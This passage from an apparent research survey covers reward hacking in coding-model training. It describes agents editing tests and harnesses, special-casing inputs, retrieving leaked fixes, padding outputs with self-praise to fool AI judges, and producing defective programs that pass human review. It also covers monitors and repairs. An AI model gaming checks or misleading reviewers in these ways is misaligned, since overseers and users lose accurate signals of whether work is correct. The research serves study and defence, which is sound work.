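| The same, plus worked examples and the known fix | 90.78 | 81.19 |

Judging whether the tests fit the task is harder because the judge has to work out from source code what the tests exercise. Even when given the known fix, the judge makes enough errors that filtering will leave some mismatched tasks in the collection and remove some good ones.

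Filtering nevertheless improved training. An internal model trained on the filtered tasks did better on two repository-repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about equally well on a third, SWE-bench Verified. The comparison covers a single model, but the improvement makes sense because a mismatched task uses up attempts and returns a misleading reward.

The Qwen team also sorted tasks by how often a model solved them. Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. Some tasks that look difficult are therefore broken, and no faithful program can earn the reward on them.

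### Attempts that exploit the test set-up

An agent working in a repository can usually read files, run commands and change things, and each of these abilities gives it a way to pass tests without solving the task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 kinds of coding shortcut, from targeting particular test cases to interfering with time limits. Most of the evidence from training concerns three broad forms of shortcut.

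- **Stored answers.** The program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, as version C of the sorting function did.
- **Altered checks.** The agent changes the tests or the harness, which is the software that runs them and reports the result.
- **Retrieved solutions.** The agent finds an existing fix, in the project's recorded history, in another copy of the code or on the internet, and submits it as its own work.

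*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on mixed tasks, describes the third form during early training. Models recovered known fixes from version history and copied working implementations from leftover build files or parallel folders. The developers removed these copies and the history that contained the fixes. They also restored the protected test files before scoring, so any edits the agent had made to them didn't count.

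Retrieval differs from the other two forms in that the submitted program may be entirely correct, in which case better tests would not catch it. A user who only wants the bug fixed might not mind. Retrieval still harms training, because the reward reinforces searching for a fix rather than working one out, and in real use there is usually no finished fix to find. The Qwen team therefore treats the behaviour as a false positive even when the output is correct, and a developer can detect it only by examining the trajectory.

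### Which shortcuts training reinforces

The Qwen team reviewed its model's trajectories for behaviours that can pass tests without honest debugging. It had already hardened the environment by removing later history from repositories and cutting internet access for tasks that did not need it. The overall success rate was 59.99%.

| Behaviour in the attempt | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
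| Retrieving solution artefacts | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the harness | 8.25% | 41.47% |

On these figures, retrieving a solution scored better than average, so training would tend to reinforce it, while tampering with the harness scored worse. The Qwen team concludes that hardening had removed much of the older tricks' advantage, but that actively searching for answers still worked. In response, it added a monitor that penalises suspicious trajectories during training.

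GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but these success rates are averages across all tasks, so they don't show which behaviours training will favour. Suppose half the tasks are easy and honest attempts pass them 95% of the time, while honest attempts at the hard half pass only 20% of the time. Suppose also that agents tamper only on hard tasks, and that these attempts pass 41% of the time. If tampering occurs in 8% of all attempts, the overall success rate is about 59%. Tampering then appears to do worse than average, even though it roughly doubles the chance of reward on the tasks where agents use it. Retrieval could instead look more effective than it is, if fixes are easiest to find for tasks that are already easy. Comparing attempts within each task would show whether either effect is present.

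Multiplying the two columns, frequency and success rate, shows that the agent tampers with the harness and passes in 3.4% of all attempts, and retrieves a solution and passes in 3.1%. A behaviour with a poor success rate can still appear in more rewarded trajectories than one with a good rate if it is more frequent. The behaviour may not have caused the pass, since an agent may tamper uselessly and then fix the bug.

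How many tasks a shortcut works on may matter even more. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this in a model small enough for them to calculate the probability of every answer. The reasoning starts from the fact that all tasks update the same weights. Let V be the pass rate, assumed equal on every task, and let u be the share of tasks whose verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. Relative to the average reward, the wrong answer scores 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If the model gives that answer equally often on every task, the average push on it is

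u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If the model's pass rate is 25%, a mistake that passes the tests on 5% of tasks gets a push of −0.20, and one that passes on 90% gets +0.65. The threshold between discouraging and encouraging a mistake is the pass rate, which rises as the model improves, so training may first encourage a shortcut and later discourage it.

Li and colleagues trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. Each problem's verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so the verifiers' error rate stayed fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the verifiers accepted. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the share ended at 16%, too small a rise to distinguish from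 chance over ten runs. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer's share rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs. Very high learning rates amplified even wrong answers that only one problem's verifier accepted. At every learning rate where training converged, wrong answers accepted on many problems ended up more common than those accepted on few. This difference disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the parameters.

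If code training works similarly, it should reinforce tampering with the test harness more than ordinary bugs. A program that loses the order of a list passes only where the tests overlook order, and tests for other tasks penalise the bug, whereas overwriting the checking file works on every task that leaves the file writable. This would explain why the honest mistakes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not become more common, though nobody has tested the explanation on code. It also affects which repairs to make first. In the multiplication experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on whether they removed mistakes the model repeated across problems.

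### Why hard tasks reward cheating

Suppose 1% of attempts at a hard task solve the problem and 4% cheat successfully. The verifier rewards 5% of attempts, and 80% of those are cheats. On an easier task, where 60% of attempts solve the problem and 4% still cheat successfully, cheats make up only about 6% of the rewarded attempts. The cheating rate is the same on both tasks, but the hard one has far fewer honest solutions among its rewarded attempts.

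With 16 attempts per task, as in Xiaomi's run, a group of attempts at the hard task has a 56% chance of including at least one pass, which gives the policy something to learn from, but only a 15% chance of including an honest solution. Nearly three-quarters of the groups that affect training therefore contain cheats and no honest solution. Discarding tasks on which every attempt fails does not remove the problem, because a single successful cheat keeps an unsolved task in the training set.

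The outcome depends on how training treats two answers with equal reward. In the mathematically ideal version of training with a KL penalty, the ratio of their frequencies stays fixed. Cheats could then rise from 4% of attempts to 80% while honest solutions rose from 1% to 20%, so the model would get better at the task even though it mostly cheated. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient training changes the ratio because it favours whichever answer is already more common, which on the hard task is the cheat.

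*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small experiment in which training made a model better at passing its verifier but worse at the task. At the start, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, but only 30.5% of all answers were correct, so 56% of the accepted answers were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers and only 2.2% were correct. All five runs moved in the same direction, as did runs from a second starting model. Each run used only 320 sampled answers, and both starting models already produced more wrong accepted answers than correct ones, as in the example above.

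The calculation holds the cheating rate constant, but agents may try to cheat more often as tasks get harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of three puzzle games with planted loopholes, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Across five levels, the cheating rate rose with difficulty for most of the five models and most of the games, though with only ten games for each combination.

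Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern in real repositories. Gui gave eight models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and each model tried each task three times. The environment had no internet access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code, so the answer could not leak. The study therefore counts how often models searched for the answer, and nearly every model did so at least once. They usually worked honestly until they got stuck, then searched the project's history, its low-level storage and finally the whole disk. In one run, the model guessed in its reasoning that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the original copy.

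Models tried to find the answer mostly on the harder tasks. The two tasks where none did were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's reward varied between repeated attempts, reasoning that the most variable tasks lie at the edge of a model's ability. A task that a model always fails has no variation, so this ranking is not very informative about tasks with a 1% success rate. Because Gui chose all 20 tasks to be hard enough to provoke cheating, the study is useful for comparing tasks but not for estimating how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

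Gui interprets the searching as a habit that models learned in training environments where answers did leak. This is plausible, since *Maco-RL* and the Qwen team both report real training environments that contained retrievable fixes. But Gui observed only finished models, not their training. The study's baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, made no attempt that Gui counts as cheating. This may be partly due to the set-up, because Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a fix.

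### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In most studies, someone has to judge whether a passing attempt cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tests that contradict the specification, so any program that passes must violate the specification. A "one-off" change alters one expected value, such as changing it to 3 when the specification says the function should return 2. A "conflicting" change adds a second test with the same input as the first but a different expected result, so no ordinary program can pass both.

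Zhong and colleagues applied both changes to 103 self-contained programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench. For the repository tasks, they confirmed that neither the original fix nor an empty change passed the altered tests. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests failed.

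GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for particular inputs, counted calls so that the same input gave a different output the second time, or built objects that compared as equal to anything. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests in the conflicting repository tasks, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

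A pass always violates the specification, but the model may not have intended to cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept using outdated settings that its task had asked it to replace, and said this was for backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the conditions. On the conflicting programming problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but on the conflicting repository tasks a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%. Allowing the agent to flag a faulty task and stop reduced the rate on those repository tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The benchmark therefore partly measures what a model does when it has no acceptable way to report that the task is broken. Hiding the tests brought cheating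 close to zero but also lowered honest performance somewhat. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from changing them, though agents could still special-case them.

The results on difficulty are the opposite of Gui's. Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a repository task when the original was easier. The two findings may be compatible. In Gui's tasks, difficulty makes honest work less likely to succeed, which makes a shortcut more attractive. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work never passes, so the tasks differ only in how hard it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs longer to understand a complicated codebase, even if it only wants to cheat.

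Shetty and Jain (2025) object that contradictory tests show whether models exploit bad specifications rather than whether they exploit real challenges. On their own benchmark, GSO, where the task is to make code run faster, they found that models exploited the evaluation even without contradictory tests. Realistic tasks are better evidence of how models behave in everyday use, but someone must then decide which passes were honest. Impossible tasks are also less artificial than they sound, since many of the Qwen team's unsolved tasks turned out to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests.

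### How readily training produces cheating

*ImpossibleBench* measures the habits of finished models. To see where those habits come from, researchers need to train a model on tasks with a known loophole. Khalifa and colleagues did this with their number puzzle, and found that a small share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data led several models to cheat.

Those examples came from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote about 16,000 worked solutions and occasionally cheated when it could not find a real one. The researchers then kept only the solutions that passed the check, which is standard practice, but this filter could not remove the successful cheats because it relied on the same faulty check they had already passed.

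The examples also influenced how models cheated. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen them overwrote the checking file in almost all of its cheats. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning instead changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach, and never overwrote the file. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples, using 5%, 10% or 20%. Across three small models, cheating took longest to appear with 5%. Llama 3.2 3B still reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every mixture, while two Qwen models levelled off at a lower rate with 5% than with the larger shares.

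The non-profit research group EleutherAI had more trouble getting models to cheat. *Investigating reward hacking* describes its testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a verifier with the matching weakness, and a secure verifier scores the same program for comparison. The problem descriptions include hints from which a model could work out the exploit. The team tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to use exploits very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and much of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker verifier missed.

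EleutherAI suspects the choice of model was responsible. The team fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

The design of the testbed may also have slowed learning. It has 26 kinds of exploit, so each works on only a small fraction of the problems, and by Li and colleagues' argument, training on the other problems would discourage its use. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, the same loophole was open on every problem. But EleutherAI varied the mixture of exploits without much success, and six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models ignored the loophole. Evidently, a shortcut that works on every problem is not enough by itself if the starting model rarely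 tries it.

In later work with 1,200 problems, EleutherAI examined models' reasoning when their first exploits appeared. The team fine-tuned the models on exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, so the timing may differ in a real run. At an early checkpoint, the model's reasoning did not mention exploiting, cheating or bypassing anything in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits. At a later checkpoint, the share fell to 16.7% of 192. The early cases looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce a program that the faulty verifier accepted, and deliberate exploitation became common only later.

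## How outputs win over reward models and AI judges

A test needs an expected result, and much of what people want from code has none. For example, a function that looks up a customer by name might paste the name straight into the database query, or it might more safely pass the name separately, so that the database cannot run it as a command. Both versions return the right customer for every ordinary name, but the first lets an attacker type a fragment of query language into the name box and read the whole table. An engineer can write a test for this attack only after thinking of it. Readability is even harder to test, because nobody can state the correct output. *The Verification Horizon* points out that fixes passing the same tests range from repairs of the underlying cause to workarounds that hide the symptom. A web page can also load without errors and still look bad or have a broken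 animation.

For such qualities, developers use a learned scorer, either a reward model or an AI judge. Most controlled experiments on how models learn to exploit these scorers use medical, scientific or general questions, so they are better evidence of how the exploitation works than of how often coding models do it.

### Training a reward model

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For each pair of answers that a person has compared, the training software computes a loss,

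loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose the network gives 0.2 to the program a reviewer preferred and 1.0 to the other. It is then predicting only a 31% chance of the reviewer's actual choice, and the loss is 1.17. The update raises the preferred program's score and lowers the other's, with a strength of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If the preferred program already led by 3 points, the strength would be only 0.05, so the network learns mostly from the pairs it gets wrong.

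This loss doesn't separate the reason for a choice from features that happen to accompany it. Suppose reviewers always choose the more readable program, and in 80% of pairs that program also has more comments. A network given only the comments would minimise its loss by scoring the more heavily commented program log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 points higher. A real network has much more information, but it will still reward comments to some extent wherever they help predict the reviewers' choices. That works well enough on the reviewers' pairs, but during reinforcement learning the policy can raise its score by adding comments to any program, readable or not.

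The Qwen team trained its coding model directly on its engineers' feedback rather than using the feedback to train a reward model. It expected a stronger policy to exploit whatever the reward model failed to capture.

### Scoring against a rubric

An AI judge with a rubric gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

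R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, positive for desirable criteria and negative for undesirable ones, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ sums over the positive criteria and Σ₋ over the negative ones. Suppose a rubric for a code change has three criteria: it handles missing files (+5), it explains each public function (+3), and it alters unrelated files (−2). A change that handles missing files, explains nothing and leaves unrelated files alone scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Adding an explanation to each public function raises the score to 1.0, even if the explanations are wrong.

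Other developers combine the verdicts differently. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following complicated instructions, gives a reward of 1 only if the response meets every criterion. The Qwen team's judge for web pages scores each item from 0 to 10, and its instructions reserve 4 to 7 for partial implementations. The judge's checklists average about 26 items, more than a third of which concern whether features work. The rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

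The Qwen team compared this judge with human annotators on 671 web tasks attempted by eight models. Its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 or 0.91, depending on which model served as the judge. But in 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, it agreed with the humans only 34–41% of the time, and the judge model with the higher correlation agreed less often. Errors on single pages can cancel out when the judge averages over hundreds of tasks, but training compares individual attempts at the same task, so it doesn't benefit from that averaging.

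### How training accumulates bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's verdict as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the amount a judge adds to the score for features unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone. It steers training because it rewards the same features every time. Noise varies unpredictably from one judgement to the next. This slows training without giving it a direction, because an attempt that gains 0.2 by luck is as likely to lose 0.2 next time. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term while average true quality is flat or falling.

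Suppose 16 attempts are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. One attempt ends by announcing that it meets every requirement, and the judge adds 0.5 for this. Under GRPO, that attempt receives an average advantage of about +2, and the others about −0.13. Once half the attempts contain the announcement, each of those still gets about +0.8. When all of them contain it, the bonus cancels out within the group, so training stops encouraging the habit but doesn't remove it.

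A real judge's score can mix quality with bias, and researchers see only the total. Wang and colleagues therefore built a testbed, CHERRL, in which they add the bias themselves. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and another adds 0.5 whenever it finds a chosen feature. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers measure quality by the rubric score alone. They tried four features on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset: particular words, a fixed three-part format, warm closing phrases, and praise of the answer itself. Self-praise also occurs without a planted bonus. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the policy added phrases to its answers that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed".

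The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to exploit the added bias in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were closing phrases on the instruction-following data and format on the health data. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover. They say gaming starts at the step where the total score has diverged from the rubric score and the feature has become common among top-scoring answers.

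| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Gaming starts (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

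Training without the added bias raised the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. All three biased runs on instruction following ended with lower scores than the untrained model, as did the self-praise run on health.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful ones. Within each dataset, gaming started later for features with a lower ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, which helps the policy start exploiting it earlier. The pattern held when they varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0. Once gaming began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly, probably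 because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly for that format, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95–100% for the other features.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when gaming begins, using a training log of tasks, rubrics, answers and total scores. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears at different steps, and narrows down the point where it starts to rise sharply. Over the six runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 46 for a general coding agent running Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed the gaming in three of the six runs even when it could see the scores. The comparison included only runs with gaming, so it did not measure false-alarm rates.

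### Longer code and the browser judge

The Qwen team encountered an unintended bias while training models to build web pages. Its original judge read the page's source code and looked at screenshots of the finished page. Screenshots cannot show whether a form rejects a bad email address or a menu opens on a click, and under the judge's instructions only the code could verify such behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote longer and longer styling code and scripts, which raised its score from the judge. Under these instructions, code that looks thorough can presumably earn credit even if it doesn't work in the browser.

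The team replaced this static judge with an interactive one that operates the page, in three stages.

1. **Planning.** A model receives the task, the rubric and a description of the page's elements, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form or pressing a key.
2. **Execution.** A program carries out the list in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
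3. **Scoring.** A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the rubric.

An agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one would behave more like a human tester. The Qwen team rejected that design because it costs more and because early mistakes affect every later step.

When the team used the interactive judge as the reward, output length stayed stable and scores on held-out tasks rose higher than with either of two static judges. The Qwen team attributes this to the reward now coming from the page's behaviour and not its source code. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the interactive judge still reads the code. The recording probably lets the judge discount code that has no visible effect. But because the list of actions is fixed, a feature that no action exercises can still earn credit from its code alone.

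The team also used the interactive judge to filter data for fine-tuning. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages per task, and the team fine-tuned it on the pages the judge kept. The model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an internal automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons against the version before fine-tuning. Repeating parts of the evaluation on the same models moved ratings by as much as 30 points, so the human result is the stronger evidence. The team did not report results for the same fine-tuning with a static judge as the filter, so the 6-point gain cannot be attributed to the browser alone.

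### Predicting which weakness training will find

The length bias came to light only after the policy had exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict such failures before training. They studied judges that compare a policy's answer to a maths problem with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, including a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated its exposure:

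exposure = (how often the policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Training cannot reinforce a pattern unless the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. If the policy produces a pattern in 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern earns about 6.1 rewards in a training step of 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers earns only about 2.3, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. A developer who looked only at the judge's acceptance rates would wrongly expect the rarer pattern to cause more trouble.

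The starting policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns only 19 times in about 175,000 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them in its fine-tuning data in varying amounts before training it against seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of those runs and was the most frequent in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, making up 3–3.8% of the data, and recorded their predictions beforehand. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six, both for which pattern would take hold and for the range of steps in which it would do so.

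A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. A judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy accepted it on only 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one of three. No run on easy problems led to exploitation. As with cheating on hard coding tasks, an accepted exploit gained more on hard problems, where its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones.

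Developers could run this audit on a coding judge by sampling the starting model on real tasks, counting the known tricks in its outputs, and submitting each trick to the judge. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples per set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates. However, the audit covers only tricks already listed, and the experiments used a single small policy.

In four more runs, the researchers simulated a repair by automatically rejecting one pattern. In two, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as in the earlier runs. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited, and it settled on a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had settled on the original.

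### Do better rubrics remove the problem or move it?

A better rubric can stop a single known trick. *AdvancedIF* added two criteria to every rubric telling the judge to look for attempts to mislead it, and reports that this fully solved the self-praise problem in its experiments. The fix may not generalise, because Lyu and colleagues' results with blocked patterns suggest that the policy may move to another trick.

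Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics to the same answers. With the weak judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

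The strong judge's remaining problem was the rubric. When the panel used the rubric to compare the trained model with the original on medical questions, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether the answer was true or left something out. Rubric writers can more easily list what a good answer should include than list all the ways it can go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because nobody retrained the model with a rebalanced rubric.

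A stronger judge still reduced the problem. On the same scale, training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science questions. Training with the strong judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31.

Every task needs its own rubric, so developers often have a language model write the rubrics, which adds another source of error. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested eleven models as rubric writers on questions that the supplied evidence could not settle. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if missing evidence proved that the drug had no effect. An attacking model that could read the rubric and was told to maximise its score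 answered 0.0% and received 100 out of 100. An honest answer that the documents gave no such figure received 36.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker's unsupported answers scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that asked only for decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models' rubrics did worse. Qin and colleagues think that detailed criteria may show an attacker which false claims to make. Rubrics built from a checked list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed on the hard tasks, though the same list also determined what counted as a failure. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because changing only the model that checked for violations gave failure rates of 33%, 67% and 76% on the same 45 attacks.

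The rubrics did much better without an attacker. Qin and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the top-scoring answer was always honest. A generated rubric may therefore be good enough for choosing among a few ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because a policy can learn from thousands of scores what the rubric rewards without reading it.

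In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, they ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. They score all attempts at the same task on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop a stock phrase or template that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward at every step.

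The researchers trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores and measured quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per token. For an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, quality peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. With 50% dropout of the rubric's criteria, it fell by 16.4 points. On medical questions, dropout helped by about 2 points, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's attempts also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was already learning to exploit.

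Dropout works less well when a rubric has redundant criteria. If three criteria restate one requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved quality on both subjects and at every model size.

Their analysis also suggests why dropout slows the decline without stopping it. Every criterion keeps its relative weight when averaged over many steps, so a shortcut that satisfies one still earns reward. Dropout mainly makes that reward less consistent, which slows learning most for answers that depend on a single criterion. It also cannot add a criterion the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false statements.

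## How defective code gets past human reviewers

Human approval is also a proxy for correct code, because a reviewer sees only part of what a program does. The reviewer reads some of the code, tries a few inputs and decides whether to approve it, often while other changes await review.

Trying a program on a few inputs provides little evidence that it is correct. If a bug affects 10% of inputs, a reviewer who tries three at random will miss it 73% of the time, while a suite of 34 random tests will miss it only 3% of the time. Reviewers also judge code by its appearance, since clear names and familiar patterns usually go with careful work. A model can learn to produce those features, or to avoid the mistakes reviewers look for first, without writing correct programs more often.

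### An experiment with student reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training can make defective programs harder for people to recognise. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model built from human judgements. The programming tasks came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

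The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how reviewers test code. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with real reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one reviewer and another. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

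Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that a 7-billion-parameter model had written for 250 problems before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one. The students did not know which version of the model had written a program, and no student saw the same problem twice.

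Training the model raised the approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share of correct programs. The reviewers' verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time before the model was trained and 45.7% afterwards. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the reviewers' false-pass rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few reviewers the increase was only just statistically significant.

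Before training, the model's defective programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests, which had played no part in the training. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so reviewers relied more on tests and less on reading. Obvious mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, became rarer. In one pair of defective programs, the trained model's version passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the problem's full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's version.

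A model can cause this change without learning anything about people. Suppose half of its defective programs fail on simple inputs and half fail only on unusual ones. Reviewers approve 10% of the first group and 70% of the second, which is 40% overall. If training fixes the failures on simple inputs but leaves those programs wrong on unusual ones, the false-pass rate rises to 70%, even though reviewers are as careful as before and no more programs are correct. Consistent with this explanation, when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness, its correctness improved and its remaining errors misled reviewers far less often.

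### Doubts about the experiment

In their post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code. They concluded that major bugs may explain much of the paper's result, because they made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They list problems in all three of the paper's set-ups, one on programming and two on questions about long passages. They corrected and re-ran one set-up and found no evidence for the paper's claim.

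This criticism mainly affects the claim that ordinary training produces misleading programs. Even without the bugs, a reward based on two easy tests is weaker than most developers would use for code. The reviewers' verdicts still help show which defects people miss, since experienced students with ten minutes per program approved nearly half of the defective ones. How often standard training would lead a model to write misleading programs remains uncertain.

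### When the agent's report is wrong

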